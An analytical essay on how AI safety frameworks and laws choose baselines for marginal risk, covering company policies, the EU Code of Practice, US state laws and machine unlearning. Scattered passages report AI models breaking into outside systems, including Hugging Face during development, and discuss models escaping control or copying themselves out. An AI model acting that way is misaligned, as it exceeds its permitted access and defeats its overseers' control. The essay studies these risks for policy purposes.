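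The main choices of B are the *pre-AI baseline* and the *post-AI baseline*, which Chen and Alaga distinguish in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the AI models already available, so it can change with every release, including the company's own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses fixed baselines to set its thresholds and can use a moving one to set safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The High threshold for AI research uses the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 as its baseline. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor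 has released an equally dangerous system with weaker ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also mixed. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Those models included GPT-4, so this baseline still includes AI. The threshold for known weapons is whether a model can significantly help people who have basic technical training, and Anthropic gives no date for that comparison.

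### Five models that each add four points

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate at a hazardous task by more than 5 percentage points, and that 40 per cent of novices succeed without any model.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 48% | 4 | 8 |
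| Third | 52% | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 56% | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 60% | 4 | 20 |

Each model stays below the limit when the company compares it with its predecessor. Against the fixed baseline, the second model already exceeds the limit and the fifth adds four times as much as the company meant to allow. If U₀ is the success rate without a model and U₅ the rate with the fifth, the steps add up to the whole:

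U₅ − U₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U₅ − U₄) = 5 × 4 = 20

A limit measured against the previous model therefore restricts each increase but not the total. If each release can add up to 5 points, k releases can add up to 5k points. The bound in differential privacy also grows over k records, but the developer can calculate the combined bound in advance. A limit per release has no combined bound unless someone also limits the number of releases.

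Small steps are also harder to detect. By the standard approximation, a trial with 90 per cent power would need about 3,200 people in each arm to distinguish 44 per cent from 40 per cent, but only about 130 to distinguish 60 per cent from 40 per cent. A company that tested each model against the previous one in a trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference five times in a row.

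Chen and Alaga warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep", according to GovAI. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the example, the company could keep its limit of 5 points per model and add a limit of 10 points against the fixed baseline, so that the third model would need the extra safeguards.

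### What the clauses allow

All six companies in GovAI's review introduced or widened their references to other models between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world.

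| Framework | What another developer's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires at High or Critical capability | OpenAI confirms the facts rigorously, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards Anthropic requires at a threshold | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI and urges the US government to regulate |
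| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security against theft of a model's parameters | The model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model meets the "critical" threshold at all | The threat would occur even without Meta's model |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the four. They still let the least careful developer set the minimum level of protection, because a company that only has to be more protective than its competitor can lower its protections almost to the competitor's level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this part of the framework the day after OpenAI published it.

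Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions when an internal committee assesses, before release, whether a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The committee considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. The framework does not explicitly apply the conditions in the table to this assessment. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards, partly because of a competitor, without describing this as an adjustment.

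In the earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September but still described some measures as much less valuable if the rest of the industry did not take them. Microsoft and Amazon mention competitors less directly. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other AI systems.

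Meta's clause differs from the others because it applies before safeguards are considered. Its framework reserves the critical threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat, meaning that the threat "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that is sufficient for the same attack. If we remove the first model, the attack can still happen with the second, so the first does not uniquely enable it. The same is true of the second, so neither model meets the threshold, even though the attack would be impossible if both were removed. GovAI notes that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and a sensible evaluator might avoid this result, but it follows from the definition as written.

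### The versions in force in December 2026

As of its 2 December update, Anthropic's website listed version 3.4, effective since July, as the company's current policy (Anthropic, 2026). The largest change came in February with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did.

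Anthropic no longer makes that commitment. Its current policy separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. It does not promise to follow the more ambitious recommendations on its own, but it has committed to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

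The default has therefore changed. Under the 2025 clause, full safeguards applied unless a competitor lacked them, so uncertainty about competitors was a reason to keep the safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, the industry-wide recommendations bind Anthropic only when it is confident about its competitors, so under the same uncertainty it is bound only by its own plan. That plan may be strong, but Anthropic is bound to do more only if competitors meet a condition that is now much harder to establish.

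Readers dispute whether the original commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, since a commitment that doesn't state its baseline can be read either way. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an earlier account of such commitments, in which a company delays a model if its safeguards aren't ready. The participant concedes that this doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be odd to infer an exception for cases where other groups aren't delaying.

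The policy keeps absolute risk as a reporting requirement. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the reports are mainly meant to be candid, including about models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. He also calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Reporting the total risk would reveal the accumulation in the five-model example but would not require anyone to stop it.

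OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the revision as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

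The existing framework remained in use during the autumn. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gave a further account of the company's safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have fully replaced the April 2025 text, so the marginal-risk clause seems to remain in place for now. The August announcement does not mention the clause. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties.

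Astra also illustrates a limit on the risk a developer can excuse by using a post-AI baseline. OpenAI defines Critical capability as one that creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The first developer to reach that level has no equally dangerous competitor to compare itself with, so its marginal risk is all of the new risk, and only later developers can claim to add little.

GovAI recorded the clauses from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in October 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

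### The case for comparing with existing models

The argument for a post-AI baseline is strongest when one model can fully replace another. If a terrorist can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, safeguards on a second model do nothing to prevent an attack. They still cost the developer money and take time to build, and they may block legitimate research. GovAI accepts that this reasoning is intuitive and that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, but it criticizes using competitors' models as the baseline.

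Google DeepMind's security clause comes close to this ideal case. Developers protect a model's parameters to prevent theft, but a thief gains little if anyone can download an equally capable model. The developer can test the downloadable model to check whether it is as capable, which is much harder to do with a closed competitor's model.

Anthropic makes a different argument for its new policy. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is about the effect of a company falling behind, so it would apply even if no two models were interchangeable. It also depends on a prediction about how other companies and governments would respond to a pause,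 which is harder to test than a model's capabilities.

### When misusers have an alternative

GovAI identifies three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards against misuse to a competitor's level without increasing the risk. Misusers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by combining the two models. GovAI assumes that the models are equally capable and does not present the list as complete.

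Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack. Each has a 10 per cent chance of success with an unprotected model and a 1 per cent chance without one. In the last two rows, the chance rises to 15 per cent for people who can combine two unprotected models. The competitor's model has no safeguards, and the company is considering removing the safeguards from its own model.

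| People who know of the competitor's model and can switch to it | Combining models helps | Expected successes with the company's safeguards | Expected successes without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | No | 6.4 | 10 |
| 100 | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| 60 | Yes | 6.4 | 13 |

The company's safeguards make a difference in every row except the first. In the last row, removing them doubles the expected number of successes, even though most of the attackers already had access to the competitor's model.

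GovAI doubts that all three conditions hold in practice. Some misusers may not realise that an existing model could help them, or may choose a well-known model over a more dangerous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require powerful hardware and technical skill. GovAI considers the third condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. Its review cites research on how attackers can misuse combinations of individually safe models.

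A competitor's model still matters despite these doubts. In the second row, the company's safeguards prevent 3.6 attacks, whereas they would prevent 9 if the competitor's model did not exist. A post-AI baseline gives a reasonable estimate of a safeguard's value if the company also estimates how many people would switch, rather than assuming that everyone would because an alternative exists.

### Accidents and loss of control

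Accidental harm does not depend on whether someone planning misuse could use another model. GovAI's examples include bad health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that conversations with a chatbot may encourage. These harms grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Suppose one competitor has 10 million users and weak safeguards, which lead to serious harm for one user in 100,000 each year, or 100 people. If a company with 90 million other users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it adds 900 victims a year to the competitor's 100.

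The comparison also fails for loss of control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same, independent chance raises the probability of at least one escape to 1.99 per cent. GovAI adds that escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching outside systems during evaluations. Similar models at other companies did not make either company's breaches less harmful. OpenAI responded by pausing some training, isolating its research systems more strictly and extending its monitoring. Whether a developer needs such measures depends on what its own model can do, so a post-AI baseline is of little help in deciding.

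### Judging another company's safeguards

A company must still establish that the conditions for misuse hold. GovAI divides this task into three steps. The company must determine that another model has crossed a capability threshold, that the other model's safeguards are weaker than the company's, and that lowering the company's safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to carry out these steps.

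The first step is difficult even for a company's own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 showed. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on public reports that exaggerate the results or use different tests. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and the model's behaviour may not show which measures were applied before release.

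When Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4, it added protection. A company that compares itself with competitors will provide less protection if it overestimates their capabilities or underestimates their safeguards, and commercial pressure favours both mistakes. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a competitor has weaker safeguards. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41 per cent. If that company then lowers its safeguards, the other four can correctly conclude that a competitor has weaker safeguards.

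Comparing a model with the least protected competitor can only lower the safety standard, and is one way to start what GovAI calls a race to the bottom, in which a single defector lowers the standard for everyone. GovAI draws a contrast with other industries. An airline would hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had caused more deaths. In European transport regulation, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB also compares a system with what already exists, but it uses the best of what exists, so the standard rises as technology improves.

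### Krueger's objection and the replies

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to judging dangerous systems by marginal risk at all. He imagines a laboratory that experiments on viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make this acceptable. GovAI notes that people do occasionally use marginal reasoning in biosecurity, since one more laboratory working with a common virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

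Krueger also makes practical objections. A company can keep each increase in marginal risk small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, as in the five-model example. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent. There are only three to ten leading developers, so dividing the total risk equally would make each responsible for between a tenth and a third of it. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, even a tenth is far too much.

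One critic challenged that division with a calculation. The critic assumed that each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, that the first to succeed determines the outcome, and that there is a 90 per cent chance its system is not safely aligned.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
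|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds much less than a third of the total because the catastrophe would probably happen without it. Krueger accepted that the simple division was too crude but replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. For example, if each of three developers had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to a total of 2.97 per cent, almost exactly a third. Krueger also pointed out that the developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, which further reduces the last developer's contribution.

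However, the critic's table also supports Krueger's case. All three developers are identical, so each can truthfully say that the world without it would be only 2.88 points safer. Together, these differences add up to 8.64 points of a total risk of 89.28. If each developer considered only its own marginal contribution, nobody would take responsibility for most of the risk. As the critic acknowledged, the calculation also leaves out any chance that the three could agree to stop.

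GovAI describes a similar problem in law. A worker works in five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure in any two of them would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

Another reply is that people who work at companies such as Anthropic do not rely on marginal risk in this sense, because they believe their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at accepting marginal risk as a standard, whatever particular people believe. Still, this belief involves a different baseline. It compares a world with a careful company in the race to one in which that company does not exist, while a safety framework has to decide about one model at a time. A company could be right that the world is better with it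 in the race and still release a model it should have held back.

### Releases that cannot be undone

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss. OpenAI reported in the model card that the larger one did not reach the High threshold even after the company fine-tuned it for biological and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, since on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version.

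The first conclusion compares gpt-oss with a fixed threshold, and the second compares it with models that people could already download. OpenAI reported both, so the decision did not rest on the post-AI baseline alone. If the model had crossed the High threshold, the decision would have had to depend much more on the second conclusion.

One argument against using existing models as the baseline for open-weight releases is that the comparison can become outdated, while the release is permanent. Suppose a company publishes a model's parameters because a competitor's closed chatbot gives equally dangerous answers. If the competitor fixes its chatbot a week later, the company's model becomes the most dangerous one available. The objection is weaker when the baseline consists of open-weight models, as it did for gpt-oss, because nobody can withdraw those either.

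Permanence makes accumulation worse, though. If the five models in the earlier example were closed services, their developer could respond to the 20-point total by adding safeguards to all of them. With open-weight models, each release would stay in the baseline for the next, and a developer who noticed the total at the fifth could do nothing about the first four.

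## Legal rules: baselines written into law

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but it can't change a baseline that others have written into a legal text. The European Union's code of practice lets developers compare a new model with an existing one and reduces some of their duties if the new model is no more dangerous. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk to exclude information that the public can already get without AI, so their baseline does not include other AI models.

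### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet these duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of developers.

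Signatories may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They set the criteria themselves but must justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. This basic test does not require comparing the model's risk with that of other models, but the comparison affects how much outside scrutiny the model needs.

An existing model can serve as a *safe reference model* for a particular risk if it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A later model must have passed the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers automatically meet the knowledge condition for their own models. For another company's model, they need enough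 information, including the model's parameters, to carry out a full assessment themselves. A competitor's closed model will therefore almost never qualify, although several company frameworks allow comparisons with such models.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model if it meets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in capability are allowed if they don't materially increase the risk, and developers must leave a wider safety margin where they are uncertain.

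The comparison applies to each risk separately. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a biology test and 50 on a hacking test, and a new model scores 55 on biology and 58 on hacking. The new model could qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. A company's next flagship model will usually score higher on both, so these provisions mainly help with smaller or cheaper versions of models the company has already assessed.

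A new model needs only one suitable reference model, so every addition to the reference class makes the test easier to pass. Risk could creep upwards if each new model were slightly more capable than its reference and then became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, though not explicitly. A model released since July 2025 can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and a model that relied on the exemptions counts as having skipped parts of it. Models from before that date can serve as references without the full assessment, but their capabilities are fixed, so fewer and fewer new models will be weak enough to be compared with them.

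### Which duties become lighter

A developer that uses the comparison must explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. The developer is then exempt from several duties.

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
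| Update the report on a leading model at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the model's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed for the same purpose | Not required if all the company's models qualify |

The developer must still identify the model's risks, run its own tests, maintain appropriate safeguards and report serious incidents. The requirements it can avoid mostly involve scrutiny by outsiders. Skipping this scrutiny saves effort when the comparison is correct, but leaves far fewer people who might notice if the comparison is wrong. The AI Office still receives the developer's justification, but may have no independent test results to compare it with.

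A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another reference model or meet all the usual duties for its newer model. Comparisons with other models can also increase a developer's obligations. If a serious incident involves a similar model, even one from another company, the developer may have to update its report.

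The Code does not define "negligible" or "material" numerically, so their effect depends largely on how the AI Office interprets them. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

### Open-weight models and the security exemption

The Code's rules on security against theft allow a much simpler comparison. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The developer doesn't have to show that the downloadable model is safe, or even that anyone has assessed it.

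The EU exemption uses the same reasoning about theft as Google DeepMind's security clause, but it is narrower in one respect, because the model must be less capable than the public one, not just about as capable. The Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as one that is better at biology and worse at programming.

The exemption also covers more than theft. The security commitment includes measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems and to detect tampering with its training data. Both problems can still cause harm when a better model is available on the internet. A developer would still have to keep the risk of losing control of its model acceptable, but would no longer have to take the security measures listed in the Code.

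Samwald and colleagues include no such exemption for safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers or training it to refuse dangerous requests, so a company whose chatbot is weaker than a downloadable model still needs appropriate safeguards. This distinction fits GovAI's doubts about how readily misusers would switch to another model.

Other AI models could still influence the safety rules indirectly. Developers may study the capabilities of competing models when they gather information about a risk. The Code names "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to build weapons as a risk, but doesn't specify what to compare the barriers with. A developer could argue that existing models have already lowered them. The AI Office could reply that the Code requires the risks from the developer's model to be acceptable, whatever other models do.

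### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and most of its duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

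The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already find in "a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model of any size, so a developer can claim this exclusion if a textbook or website gives the same answer, but not if only a competitor's chatbot does.

SB 53 uses a pre-AI baseline with no fixed date. OpenAI compares some capabilities with the tools of 2021, whereas SB 53 uses whatever non-AI sources exist when someone applies the definition. If a user posts a chatbot's dangerous instructions on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and another developer could then claim that its model only repeats public information. The law doesn't address this case, so AI output could gradually enter a baseline that was meant to exclude it.

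The exclusion also depends on whether similar information is available elsewhere, which an uplift trial does not measure. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 40 to 65 per cent, with 10 points of the increase coming from finding public instructions faster and 15 from advice on mistakes that no public source covers. A trial would measure the full 25-point increase, but on a literal reading, SB 53 might exclude the 10 points. A model that combines facts from dozens of papers into one clear procedure is a harder case, because the procedure may not exist elsewhere in a similar form even though the facts are public.

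SB 53's definition also avoids a problem with Meta's test. Two interchangeable models can each fall outside that test, because the threat would still exist if either one were absent. SB 53 requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, which both models could do on an ordinary reading.

The legal consequences are fairly limited. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. The law sets no maximum risk and doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It also doesn't appear to stop a company from adopting a clause that lowers its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, as long as the company publishes the clause and follows it. However, a developer could be making a misleading statement if it denied that its model posed a catastrophic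 risk only because other chatbots were equally dangerous. The law prohibits misleading statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The baseline is also harder to change than the range of models the law covers. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this requirement does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the baseline.

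### Where the wording came from

The exclusion developed from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a different test, under which a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or that probably performed about as well as such models. The baseline was therefore a world without any covered model, not just without one company's model.

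By August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had moved the comparison into an exclusion for harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public without using a covered model or a version derived from one. By then, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to count as covered. Read literally, the exclusion left cheaper AI models in the baseline. A developer could have treated dangerous instructions from a $20 million model as public, however new that model was.

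SB 53 closed this gap by replacing "covered model" with "foundation model". It also required the public information to be in a similar form, which narrows the exclusion. But it dropped the reference to an ordinary person, which may widen the exclusion, because a paper that only specialists could find might now count as public.

The baseline would also have mattered more under SB 1047 than it does under SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while under SB 53 the baseline mainly affects what developers must assess and disclose.

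### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted California's exclusion word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modelled on the other two laws.

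The laws differ more in how they may affect the baseline's use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. So although the definition of risk does not count a competitor's model as a source of public information, a developer could still point to that model in a dispute about who caused an actual disaster.

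The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must report material departures from the law's requirements. With this access, the auditor may be able to check whether information that the developer treats as public really is available without AI. California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither law requires such an annual audit.

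### How the railways keep a baseline from drifting

GAMAB, the European transport principle, takes its name from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning "overall at least as good". For railways, it requires a new system's overall level of risk to be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system. If the existing systems have risk levels r₁ to rₙ₋₁, the new one must satisfy

rₙ ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

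Adding a system to the reference class can therefore only make the test stricter. GAMAB also allows no extra risk for each new system, so risk can't accumulate as it did in the example of five AI models that each added four points.

The word "overall" lets engineers accept a slightly less safe door mechanism if better signalling compensates for it. The EU Code doesn't allow this kind of trade-off between its named risks. When a developer assesses the risk from biological weapons, it can't count a model's greater safety on cyberattacks.

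GAMAB works well for railways partly because existing systems have long accident records and a level of risk that the public broadly accepts. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, and the first model with a new dangerous capability has no existing equivalent. GAMAB also limits the risk of each system but not the total risk across systems. If a second railway line carries as many passengers as the first at the same risk per journey, the expected number of deaths doubles.

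### One model under each rule

Suppose that 40 per cent of novices succeed at a hazardous task with a search engine, and 65 per cent succeed with a company's new chatbot. The success rate is also 65 per cent with the company's previous model and with a competitor's closed chatbot. It is 66 per cent with a downloadable model, which is also slightly more capable than the new chatbot in every other respect. The new chatbot therefore raises the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with a search engine, but not at all compared with the other AI models. Assume also that the previous model has passed a full EU assessment, that the new one is large enough for the US laws to apply, and that the task could lead to mass casualties.

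| Rule | Treatment of the new chatbot |
|---|---|
| EU Code, outside scrutiny | The previous model can serve as the reference, so the company can probably skip independent testing for this risk. The competitor's chatbot can't serve as one, because the company knows too little about it. |
| EU Code, security | The chatbot is exempt because the downloadable model is more capable. |
| EU Code, safety measures | There is no exemption. The company needs appropriate safeguards and may release the chatbot only if its risks are acceptable. |
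| California, New York and Illinois | The other AI models don't count. The 25 points do, except where they come from information with a similar non-AI source. The company must cover the risk in its framework and assessments but may still release the chatbot. |
| SB 1047 as passed | The result depends on the downloadable model. If it was cheap enough to fall outside the bill, its answers could count as public information. |
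| GAMAB, if it applied to AI | The chatbot passes only if its overall risk, including the effect of its safeguards, is no higher than that of the safest equivalent model. |

Small changes in the facts can alter several of these results. If the downloadable model were only as capable as the chatbot, the security exemption would disappear. If the company had no earlier model to use as a reference, it would normally need independent testing. Neither change would affect the result under the three state laws, whose baseline is stricter because it ignores other AI models. The EU Code can have stronger consequences, though, because a company that follows it can't release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

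## Which guarantees imply which

The chatbot in the last example adds 25 points over a search engine and nothing over other AI models, so its developer could truthfully report either figure. A reader given a guarantee against one baseline often needs to know whether it implies a guarantee against another. It does only if every system that meets the first guarantee also meets the second, so a single counterexample rules it out.

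| If this holds | does this follow? | Argument or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for one record | Closeness to a model retrained without that record | Yes. The definition limits exactly this difference. |
| Differential privacy for one record | Closeness to a model retrained without many records | Not usefully. The limit weakens with every record. |
| Exact deletion on request | Privacy for the people who stay | No. The retrained model can reveal their data. |
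| Exact deletion of a work and all its copies | Near access-freeness for that work | Yes, with k = 0. The retrained model is itself a model without access. |
| Near access-freeness | Deletion of the work | No. The parameters can store a text that the model never outputs. |
| Exact deletion of a document | Loss of the facts in it | No. Other documents may state them. |
| Exact deletion of a text | Inability to reproduce it | No. Fragments and near-copies may remain. |
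| No knowledge of a subject | Inability to answer questions on it | No. A user or a search tool can supply the facts. |
| Knowledge of a subject | Uplift | No. People may get the same help from the internet. |
| No uplift over existing models | No uplift over a world without AI | No. Existing models may already provide a lot. |
| No uplift over a world without AI | No uplift over existing models | Yes, unless existing models make people worse at the task. |

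### Privacy and deletion

Differential privacy is enough to satisfy a single deletion request, but with many requests the result can differ completely from retraining. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, imagine that all n people in a dataset ask for deletion. Retraining would then produce a model that has learned nothing, while a differentially private model that the developer never updates would stay as accurate as before.

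Cohen and colleagues consider the private model acceptable under their own definition, *deletion-as-control*. It lets a company use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the company's records must be about as likely as they would be if only other people had contacted it and had sent the same messages they actually sent. A public bulletin board can meet this standard by taking down Alice's posts, even if Bob has reposted them. It cannot meet the stricter standard of Garg and colleagues, which requires that nobody be able to tell Alice was ever there. Cohen and colleagues prove that the stricter standard implies theirs, and the bulletin board shows that the reverse is false.

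Deletion also does little to protect the people who stay. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the median to show this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand, and a company publishes the median, 30. If the two lowest earners leave, the correctly recomputed median is 40, the exact salary of someone who stayed. An attacker who controlled the two lowest entries could cause this deliberately. For certain tasks, a few such accounts are enough to make any perfectly retrained system reveal almost its whole dataset. The paper isn't a case against existing deletion methods, some of which also meet the new definition it proposes.

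For repeated requests, Benarroch and colleagues call the cumulative and counterfactual baselines "not directly comparable", but exact deletion connects them in one direction. If every request, even an empty one, leaves a model with the same distribution as one retrained on the remaining data, then the real model and the counterfactual baseline both have that distribution and so match. If each is only within ε of it, with δ = 0, they can differ by up to 2ε. The reverse does not hold. In the earlier example of 20 deletions, a bound of 0.5 for each person allowed a bound of 10 for all of them together.

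### Text that survives its own deletion

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers often expect one method to achieve two different goals. *Removal* takes data out of training, while *suppression* makes certain outputs less likely by altering the finished model or filtering its answers.

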